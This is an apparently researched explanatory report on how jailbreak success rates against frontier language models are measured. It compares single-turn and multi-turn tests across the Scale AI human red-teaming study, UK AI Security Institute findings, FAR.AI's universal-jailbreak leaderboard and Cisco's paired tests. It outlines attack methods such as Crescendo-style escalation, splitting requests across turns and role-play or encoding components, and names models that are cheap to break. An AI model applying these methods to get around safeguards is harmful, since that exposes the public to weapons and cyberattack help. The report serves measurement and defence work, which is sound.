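# Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreak success on frontier models across releases

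## What the two success rates measure

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to give such help anyway. Companies and researchers deliberately try to jailbreak models to measure this weakness, a practice known as red-teaming. They mostly report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a judge rules that the attack worked.

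Single-turn tests send the model one message and score the reply, while multi-turn tests let the attacker keep talking. For several leading developers, single-turn tests now give low success rates and multi-turn tests give higher ones. Whether this means developers have solved single-turn jailbreaks and made no progress on multi-turn ones depends a good deal on what the two rates count.

### How a model learns to refuse

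A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous questions. Refusals come from a later stage of training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the steps. The developer first fine-tunes the model on sample replies that show the desired behaviour. People then compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new replies. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards replies that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. If the people comparing replies prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for a poison, this process moves the model towards refusing.

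Training makes a model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't give the model a hard rule. An attacker looks for inputs that don't resemble those examples.

OpenAI has also moved away from treating refusal as a yes-or-no matter. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training method for GPT-5, in which the reward penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and gives credit for safe help. A model trained this way may answer part of a borderline question and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous. Such a reply would count as a successful attack in a test that counts everything short of a refusal, but not in one that looks for harm.

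Trained refusals are only one layer of protection. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also lists system-level classifiers that screen for abuse and offline detection that happens afterwards. A tester can therefore attack either the model alone or the product built around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports jailbreak tests on the model alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces the benchmarking company's safety index, mixes the two targets. The company tests proprietary models through their makers' own interfaces, but runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers.

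### From replies to a rate

Every ASR is measured with a test harness that has four parts: a list of requests, an attacker, a budget and a judge. The requests are the harmful things the attacker wants. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 159 harmful behaviours from the public collection HarmBench and reports the percentage on which the attacker succeeded. The attacker is the person or program that turns each request into messages.

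The budget limits the attacker's turns, retries, restarts, time or money. Most studies fix the budget and report the success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead reports the cost of a reliable jailbreak. In July 2026, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

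A judge, far more often a model than a person, decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. Some judges answer yes or no, while others grade on a scale, which requires a cut-off for success. Whether the judge reads only the last reply or the whole conversation matters when an attacker collects a forbidden answer in pieces over several replies.

The ASR also depends on whether successes are counted per request or per attempt. If, hypothetically, an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, the ASR is 50% per request and 5% per attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but that published figures generally give the share of goals the attacker reached.

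An attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how much damage a successful attack could do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is meant to grade that separately. An ASR also should not be inferred from a general safety score. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model can score higher by answering more harmless requests without becoming more resistant to attack.

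### One turn or many

Zhang and colleagues write a conversation in a notation that makes the difference between the two kinds of attack easy to see. At turn t the attacker sends a prompt q_t and the model M produces a reply r_t:

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

H_{t-1} contains every earlier prompt and the model's reply to it. A single-turn attack has one prompt and one reply, so the history is empty and the formula reduces to r_1 = M(q_1). The attacker can influence the reply only through q_1. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker also influences H, which includes the model's own replies. An early reply that is harmless by itself becomes part of the input for the next one. The final prompt can then be short and vague because the history supplies its meaning.

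Crescendo-style escalation is the best-known multi-turn jailbreak. The attacker opens with harmless questions about a subject and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, each building on what the model has already written. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all then at Microsoft, first published the method under the name Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, which came out as a preprint in April 2024 and later appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium of 2025. They also built Crescendomation, a program that runs the escalation without a human.

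*Speak Out of Turn*, a February 2024 preprint, had already shown the weakness by splitting harmful requests into sub-questions and spreading them over a dialogue. It argued that the weakness arose because safety training ignored multi-turn conversation altogether.

### Who writes the attack, and whether it reacts

The number of turns in an attack doesn't determine who writes the messages or whether the attack adapts, though people often use "multi-turn" as shorthand for these properties. The messages may come from a human red-teamer or, in an automated attack, from a program or another language model. A static prompt set is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes with the model's replies or with the defence in place.

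| Attack or test | Turns | Author | Reacts to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's static jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra | one prompt | attacker models | no |
| PAIR | one per attempt | a language model | yes |
| Recorded human conversations, sent again to a newer model | many | people | no |
| Crescendo by hand | many | a person | yes |
| Crescendomation | many | a program | yes |

PAIR is hard to classify as single-turn or multi-turn. In this attack, a language model writes a jailbreak prompt, sees the target's response, and rewrites the prompt, usually succeeding within about twenty queries. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as multi-turn, while *X-Teaming*, the paper that introduced a multi-agent attack of that name, classifies it as single-turn. Both classifications are defensible, because the attacking model keeps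 a running conversation with its own feedback, but the target receives each new prompt with no conversation history. In the notation above, PAIR is single-turn and adaptive, so a high success rate for it would not be evidence that conversation history weakens a model.

Comparing two tests of one model can cause the same confusion. The static evaluation in the Astra card uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models, and OpenAI scores it by the share of prompts the model refused. In the card's multi-turn evaluation, the attackers probe the model and change strategy over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. The two evaluations therefore differ in the number of turns, how much the attacker adapts, and the counting rule. If the model does worse on the multi-turn evaluation, nobody can tell from the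 two scores how much of the drop comes from the extra turns.

### A claim in three parts

The popular account of jailbreak resistance joins three statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Single-turn ASR on frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) fell from release to release.
2. Multi-turn ASR, from human attackers and from crescendo-style escalation, stayed high over the same releases.
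3. Developers' training on static prompt sets is the reason for the difference.

Checking the claims about trends requires running one harness, with the same requests, attackers, budgets and judge, on successive releases. A single test of this year's models cannot show a trend, however large the difference between its single-turn and multi-turn rates. Checking the causal claim requires either knowing what developers trained on or running an experiment that varies the training. That claim could be false even if both trends are real, since multi-turn attacks might succeed more often simply because they give the attacker more tries.

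The causal statement also appears as background in other work. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence against multi-turn attacks, reviews the attack literature and concludes that long conversations get past safety mechanisms "designed primarily for single-turn interactions". The attack papers it lists show that such conversations succeed, but not what the developers trained on. The description may also be going out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new robustness training for making GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This is a developer's account of its own tests, but it makes it unsafe to assume that current models were trained only on fixed lists of single prompts.

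The word "gap" is also ambiguous in the statements about trends. A gap is the difference between multi-turn and single-turn ASR for one model at one time. A divergence is a gap that grows from one release to the next. Nearly every model can have a gap even if there is no divergence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that single-turn ASR is 10% and multi-turn ASR is 60% on an older release, and that they are 2% and 25% on a newer one. The difference has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 23, while the ratio has grown from 6 to 12.5. The difference is the number of additional requests per hundred that succeed when the attacker continues the conversation. The ratio is how many times as often multi-turn attacks succeed as single-turn ones. Here the multi-turn rate has fallen by more than half, so the claim that it "stayed high" is doubtful, yet someone who quoted only the ratio could report that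 the problem had doubled. Had the multi-turn rate stayed at 60%, the difference would have grown to 58 points and the ratio to 30. The popular account depends on roughly this pattern, in which both measures increase.

The ratio also becomes unstable when single-turn rates are close to zero. On a list of 159 requests, a rate of about 2% means three successes. If the multi-turn rate is 25%, the ratio is about 13 with three single-turn successes, 20 with two and 10 with four, so one doubtful verdict by the judge can move it from 13 to 20 or 10.

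### Why rates from different papers do not line up

Subtracting a single-turn rate in one paper from a multi-turn rate in another does not give a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why with a medical analogy: a new drug isn't shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. An ASR likewise estimates an underlying probability, and two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and each study measured its own accurately.

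One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, an older attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The GCG figure was based on one reply per request, while the 89% figure was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap is weak evidence that the newer attack is stronger. Multi-turn attacks usually include retries and restarts, so comparing them with one-shot tests can easily mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that using the same budget and judge for every attack changed the ranking of published multi-turn attacks.

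Comparisons of success rates can mislead even when the same judge scores every model. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that both truly give in on half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46% if the judge wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies from the first model and 16% from the second, and misses 10% and 24% of their real successes. Wrongly flagged replies distort the ASR most when the true rate is low. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will report an ASR of 2% for a model that never gives in, and reported single-turn rates are now approaching that level.

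The test requests also differ. The same paper found that one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes questions that no reasonable policy forbids, such as how to use adult dating apps. Older models "failed" on 31% to 52% of that set with no attack.

Success rates also depend on which runs the denominator includes. Sheta and colleagues ran an automated Crescendo attack on 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and report a 74.5% success rate, or 149 successes. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacker's prompt had grown too long for the software. The paper says it does not count these as failures of the attack, but they remain in the denominator. Without them, the success rate would be 100%. *X-Teaming* reports 46% for Crescendo on HarmBench. Both figures are for attacks called Crescendo on HarmBench requests, but they don't show which target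 model was safer.

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time. The card includes new scores for some older models, but OpenAI may have tested later versions of those models than the ones it first released.

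## Human red-teamers against models that resist automated attacks

One experiment with human red-teamers is much of the reason people believe that conversations can jailbreak models that resist single prompts. In August 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model testing, gave professional red-teamers up to half an hour each to talk a defended language model into a harmful answer. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the red-teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of requests, depending on the defence. Automated attacks succeeded on 10% or less against three of the four defences.

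### The Scale AI experiment

Li and colleagues used 240 requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright. The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, each with a different built-in defence. RR (representation rerouting) and CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it breaks off or produces gibberish when it approaches harmful content. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. DERTA (decoupled refusal training) teaches the model to refuse partway through a harmful reply as well as at its start. The researchers tested the models without external filters.

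Li and colleagues ran six published automated attacks with their default settings. Four work from the model's replies, while AutoPrompt and GCG also use its weights and gradients, which a chatbot user never sees. They also calculated a combined success rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. Crescendo was the obvious multi-turn attack to add, but its code wasn't public yet.

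The red-teamers worked in a chat window. They could send as many messages as they liked and choose between three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are, but they couldn't edit the model's replies or write the opening of an answer for it. Most of them had already tested at least three frontier language models before release. Each request went through these steps:

1. One red-teamer spends up to 30 minutes on the request and rates the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success. After a partial success, a second red-teamer starts again from scratch without seeing the first one's work.
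2. A reviewer checks each full success against HarmBench's definition. If the reviewer rejects it, a third red-teamer starts from scratch, and another reviewer checks that attempt.
3. OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads the conversations that the reviewers approved and discards those it doesn't consider harmful.

The table gives the ASR per request as a percentage. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and a dash means there is no figure.

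| Defence | Human red-teamers | Any of the six automated attacks | PAIR | GCG | Zero-Shot | AutoPrompt | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 16.2 | 23.8 | 34.2 | 29.6 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – | 0.0 |

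On the three defences that Li and colleagues tested with both human and automated attacks, humans had a higher success rate than the combined automated attacks by 19.6 percentage points (DERTA), 43.4 points (RR) and 65.4 points (LAT). They warn against subtracting the automated success rate from the human one for CYGNET, because its developers may have tested it with a different system prompt. The human success rate on CYGNET was 70.4%, or 169 of 240 requests. This excludes another 17 requests on which the red-teamers succeeded only after CYGNET's safety mechanism had triggered, because the public chat page would have ended the conversation at that point.

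Li and colleagues summarise their result as human success above 70% against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks, but the results in their table vary by defence. Humans broke RR on only about half the requests, and DERTA already failed against automated single-turn attacks. LAT fits the summary best, as no single automated attack succeeded on more than 6% of requests and humans succeeded on 75%.

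The human lead doesn't seem to come from lenient judging. GPT-4o often accepted automated attacks that got an answer to only part of the request or to something else, so a human reviewer had to confirm each success. Human attacks had to pass the reviewers and then GPT-4o, which rejected between 6% and 12% of the conversations the reviewers had approved. Without the GPT-4o check, the human success rate on RR would have been about 58%.

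CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against human red-teamers, though the caveat about CYGNET's figures applies here too. The comparison between RR and LAT is cleaner. The combined automated attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against RR and 10.0% against LAT, but the red-teamers' success rate was nearly 24 points higher against LAT. The automated scores alone would have given a developer little basis for choosing between them.

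A second experiment tested RMU, an "unlearning" method that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Li and colleagues rewrote 43 multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology as open questions and tested whether attackers could recover the answers. Few of the red-teamers knew much biology, and half an hour was too short, so the researchers dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The human success rate was 25.6 points higher than that of the combined automated attacks, but lower than the human rate against any of the HarmBench defences. The researchers suspect that recovering technical knowledge takes attackers who know the field. If so, a general red-teamer's failure on a biology question is weak evidence of what a biologist could extract.

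### People and extra turns changed together

Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. This figure ties the human lead to conversation more directly than any other, but it doesn't show that the attacks needed multiple turns. The red-teamers had no reason to finish in one message. If an opening message drew a refusal, they wrote another, and nobody measured how many of the same requests they could have broken with a series of separate single prompts. The other 8.38% is therefore not a single-turn ASR for humans.

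The experiment compares programs that send single prompts with people who hold conversations. It doesn't test people limited to one message or programs that can converse, so it can't separate the effect of extra turns from that of human ingenuity. Also, up to three people could work on one request, each could vary the temperature, and they had a time limit, while the programs had a step limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and ask readers not to treat the results as a one-to-one comparison. They suggest restricting red-teamers to a single turn as future work, and later researchers have approached the question by rewriting human conversations as single prompts.

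Some of the red-teamers' tactics clearly depended on having multiple turns. Li and colleagues sorted the successes by main tactic, using a list of seven that Scale had developed during its commercial work. One, "hidden intention streamline", is essentially crescendo-style escalation, and it worked against all four defences. Obfuscation, which buries the request in harmless material, and direct requests also worked against all four, though neither needs a conversation. The red-teamers could name only one tactic per success, so these categories don't show how much escalation contributed when they combined it with another tactic.

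Multiple turns did not always help the red-teamers. In a survey after the experiment, they said that one gibberish reply from RR ruined the rest of the conversation and forced them to restart, and that LAT was very hard to bring back once it had refused. Against defences like these, several fresh conversations can work better than one long one. This behaviour also made RR less usable, since one red-teamer found that it could collapse into gibberish over ordinary questions about medicine.

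The targets also limit the conclusions, because they were research defences on an 8-billion-parameter model, without the extra layers that surround commercial products. The study has no results for Llama 3 without a defence, so it doesn't show how much protection the defences gave against people. One red-teamer thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than the ordinary model. And because the researchers tested each target only once, in the summer of 2024, the study can show a gap between human and automated attacks but not whether that gap is widening.

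Scale published some of the red-teamers' prompts as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, an average of 5.4 per conversation, along with the main tactic, the time taken, the sampling temperature and the red-teamer's notes. Scale removed the models' replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Li and colleagues' page for the dataset, researchers must apply for access and may not use it commercially.

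MHJ is useful because human red-teaming is expensive, but the people who wrote its prompts were reacting to a small Llama model. When the prompts are sent to a newer model, the fourth message may refer to something that model never wrote. MHJ then becomes a static set of multi-turn prompts, without the skill that made the original attacks work, which was noticing what the model had just conceded and building on it. A low success rate for MHJ on a 2026 model would show that the old scripts no longer work, but a person who could see the replies might still do much better.

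### Expert attacks on frontier systems

The best public evidence on how skilled people fare against commercial frontier systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with developers to stress-test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a range of harmful requests, which is harder to achieve than getting one forbidden answer.

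The Institute also compares two such tests for biological misuse on systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, while the later one took more than seven hours and required inventing a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well. The Institute estimates that expert effort rose roughly 40-fold.

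These figures are sound, but they are only two measurements, of two unnamed systems. The UK government's announcement describes the change as happening "between model generations", which could suggest an old and a new version of the same product, but the Institute refers only to "two leading systems". This matters because the maker has a large effect on how long a jailbreak takes. In a talk that December, *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Xander Davies said that his team took around 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and around five hours to jailbreak others from different providers (Davies, 2025). If models on sale at the same time can differ tenfold, part of a 40-fold difference between two unidentified systems may come from who built them.

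The subject of the request matters at least as much. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the gap to developers concentrating resources on a narrow set of dangers. He says this also explains why a company's safety document can make a model look robust while people on social media get offensive output from it within the day. The Institute adds that even in a well-defended category, some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

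The Institute found little sign that models resist attacks better as they become more intelligent. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning with their resistance to attacks from a public competition run with Gray Swan AI, and capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097). Davies sees a slight positive trend in the same data but thinks it is far too weak to explain improvements on the scale of 10 minutes to seven hours. He attributes those to separate classifiers around the model and extra robustness training.

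Reports on 2026 models are consistent with the Institute's earlier finding. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. For the later GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent also says that OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, so they may not work on the public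 model.

The seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology and the six-hour figure from 2026 is for cybersecurity, where developers began building strong safeguards at a different time. The Institute's team also had another year's experience of breaking models by 2026. The similar figures therefore don't show whether an attacker of constant skill would have found the newer system easier or harder to break.

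The Institute's published figures count expert time and don't separate single-prompt attacks from attacks that take a conversation. A universal jailbreak has to keep working over many exchanges to be useful because, as Davies explains, the harmful processes he has in mind require them. But it might be one elaborate prompt that the attacker pastes at the top of each new question, or it might work only as a conversation develops.

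### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also tried to put a price on this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected, mostly from public sources, 67 jailbreak components such as role-play framings and ways of encoding text, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified 500 more by hand, drawing on what usually works. The team ran these against the models in July 2026, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

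Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests from a subject area and kept it if it worked on at least half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests for that subject. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and subject.

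| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs assume a random search by someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to build the tools, so the ratio between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistical lower bounds. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate may still be about one in a thousand, and finding a working attack would then take many more attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the lowest cost as $24, for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5.

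Each attack consisted of one user message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up that stayed the same whatever the model replied, so these weren't conversations in the sense that matters for Crescendo. Timm and colleagues call these attacks static. They left out attacks that adapt to the target because searching against a live model for every request would have been too expensive. The counts pool attacks with and without a follow-up, so they aren't pure single-turn rates, but they are much closer to a single-turn test than to a multi-turn one. On that reading, two of the four leading developers hadn't solved even the easier problem of resisting single-turn attacks by July 2026. The published account of single-turn progress mostly describes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

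The expert's attacks found 10 biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 that Grok 4.5 no longer had, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

The leaderboard helps with a question Li and colleagues left open, how much of the human advantage comes from skill rather than extra turns, because it varies skill without allowing conversation. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one subject, against about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and about 2%. A person who chose the attack components in advance and never saw a reply therefore did more than ten times as well as chance. Some of the human lead in the Scale experiment may likewise have come from knowing what works, with the extra turns contributing less than the headline result suggests. However, the baseline here is a random generator, which is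 much weaker than GCG or PAIR. Success rates for the expert and the random search also correlated at 0.93 across models and subjects. Expertise raised the average success rate on every model, generally most where safeguards were already weakest, but it produced no universal jailbreak on the models with strong safeguards.

Finding no universal jailbreak is also a weaker result than it sounds because the automated judge missed many successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues checked the judge against 600 replies that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold. The judge probably makes fewer errors on the most complete answers, since otherwise so many attacks on Grok could hardly have qualified. Even so, the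 counts are more likely too low than too high.

Both static and adaptive attackers have tested GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's prepared attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any subject, while the UK Institute's experts had earlier built one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so FAR.AI may have tested a harder target, and the two groups used different requests and thresholds. Still, a model that resists 1,500 prepared attacks could plausibly be jailbroken by people who spend a working day studying how it responds. Timm and colleagues expect this, noting that the success of static attacks tends to level off against the most robust models and that adaptive attacks can do better.

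A universal jailbreak is also a strict standard, and a model without one can still produce harmful answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated campaign drew 1,315 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. At least four of five judge models confirmed each reply, with no human expert involved. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The results are compatible because the study counted individual harmful replies, while FAR.AI counted attacks that work on three-quarters of a subject. Which measure matters more depends on the harm. A single abusive message can do damage on its own, whereas someone trying to build a weapon needs dependable answers to a long series of questions.

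### Success rates at a given level of effort

Experts eventually break every model, but the best models have become much harder to break. Both findings make sense if attack success rate (ASR) is treated as a function of effort. Suppose A(b) is the share of attacks that succeed within a budget b, measured in hours or dollars. Experts still break every model when b is large, but for the best models A(b) now stays low until b reaches a higher value than before.

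The UK Institute's two systems show how the success rate for the same attacks depends on the time limit. With 30 minutes, the limit that Scale gave each red-teamer, the earlier system counts as broken and the later one as safe, so the success rate falls from 100% to 0% and testers will report that the problem is solved. With eight hours, both systems count as broken, so the rate stays at 100% and testers will report no progress.

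The second part of the popular account is that multi-turn success by humans "stayed high". For skilled attackers with no firm limit, it has stayed at about its maximum because the Institute kept going until it found something, so the success rate gives no information about trends. The available evidence that expert attacks became harder is all in the time column. An account that quotes only success rates leaves it out.

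Mean time to a successful jailbreak can understate the effort needed to break a model because it excludes requests on which the red-teamers failed. In Scale's data, Li and colleagues report means of 12.6 minutes for DERTA, 13.9 for RR, 16.5 for CYGNET and 17.3 for LAT. RR had the second-shortest time but by far the lowest success rate, so its average excludes the most requests.

A rough correction is to include the time spent on failed requests. If each failure took a full half-hour, red-teamers spent about 17 minutes per success against DERTA, 27 against LAT, 29 against CYGNET and 42 against RR. These figures are approximate because some requests went to a second or third person and some red-teamers may have given up early. But the order now matches common sense, and each success against RR took about two and a half times as long as one against DERTA.

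The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on who attacks it and what they already know. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The 10-minute figure excludes the work other people did to discover and publish the weakness, and the same attack on the same model would have taken far longer a year earlier. Davies also says that his team's methods have become more sophisticated each time defenders improved, so seven hours of the team's work in 2025 may represent more protection than seven hours in 2023. The Institute expects that novices would need far longer than its experts.

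Developers also collect their own data on the effort that jailbreaks take. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's account of the separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs, describes a programme in which outside red-teamers try to find one strategy that gets Claude to answer eight dangerous questions. Anthropic treats success on more than five of the eight as a high-risk vulnerability. It records the number of queries and the development time, though participants report the time themselves. It excludes queries from anyone whose messages the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because they may not have been attacking. This might also exclude people who found a jailbreak that rarely triggered the classifiers.

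It is unclear whether an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours makes the public safer. A determined group can easily spend seven hours, and needs to do so only once, since a universal jailbreak can be reused on every later question until the developer blocks it. But finding one takes skills that few people have, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account and close it. The weakest available model also limits how much the strongest safeguards can achieve, because someone who fails with GPT-5.6 Sol can switch to a model that costs $58 to break, if that model is capable enough for what they want.

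No one appears to have published a repeat of the Scale experiment, in which people and programs attacked the same requests, on frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest study, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), is less ambitious. It analyses a red-teaming challenge in which people attacked models through dialogue, and sorts the attempts by technique. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, about half the total. Success rates for the main families of technique ran from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for a family labelled data poisoning. These are rates per dialogue, from participants with limited time, so they don't contradict Scale's much higher rates per request. The highest success rate in the challenge came from a side category in which participants reused attack strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search, which is surprising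 if human conversation beats automation.

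## Paired single-turn and multi-turn tests of the same models

Testing the same models with single prompts and conversations at about the same time avoids many of the problems of comparing rates from different papers. The broadest such test of closed models, whose weights are private, comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report that each of the 15 models they tested was vulnerable to some multi-turn attacks. These attacks succeeded more often than single prompts on most of the models, but less often on three Amazon models.

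### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each received the same 2,006 single prompts, and the single-turn ASR is the share that succeeded. The prompts went beyond plain requests for harmful content. Many used manipulation templates, such as impersonation or rewording, and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates.

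In the multi-turn test, the attacker could change approach from one message to the next. The test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The multi-turn ASR is the share of attacks that succeeded. Conversations averaged 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success would normally be higher.

The table gives both rates, the difference in percentage points, and the multi-turn rate divided by the single-turn rate.

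| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 2.19–3.64% | 12.97–16.20% | about +9 to +14 | about 4 to 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 1.8 |
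| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 2.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 0.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 0.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 0.5 |

Two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full GPT-5.4.

The Claude and GPT models fit the popular account best. GPT-5.4 failed on about 55 of the 2,006 single prompts and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 44, a difference small enough to be chance. On multi-turn attacks, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Opus 4.5. Single-turn scores were even less informative about Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Nova 2 Lite. Both failed on about 34% of single prompts, but Grok failed on 88% of multi-turn attacks and Nova 2 Lite on 8%.

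The word "collapse" in Conley and Chang's subtitle describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok better than the other models. The median multi-turn ASR across the 15 models is 16.20%, but those two models raise the mean to 27.5%.

The differences between developers are probably real. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published two months later, FAR.AI used a different set of attacks and also found newer Grok and Gemini models much easier to break than the Claude and GPT models.

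### Why the Amazon models reverse

A multi-turn attacker can open with the best single-turn prompt and keep going if it fails. With the same requests and judge, a competent multi-turn attacker therefore can't do worse than a single-turn one. Nova Lite's fall from 63.61% in the single-turn test to 28.87% in the multi-turn test must come from some other difference between the tests, not from conversation making the model safer.

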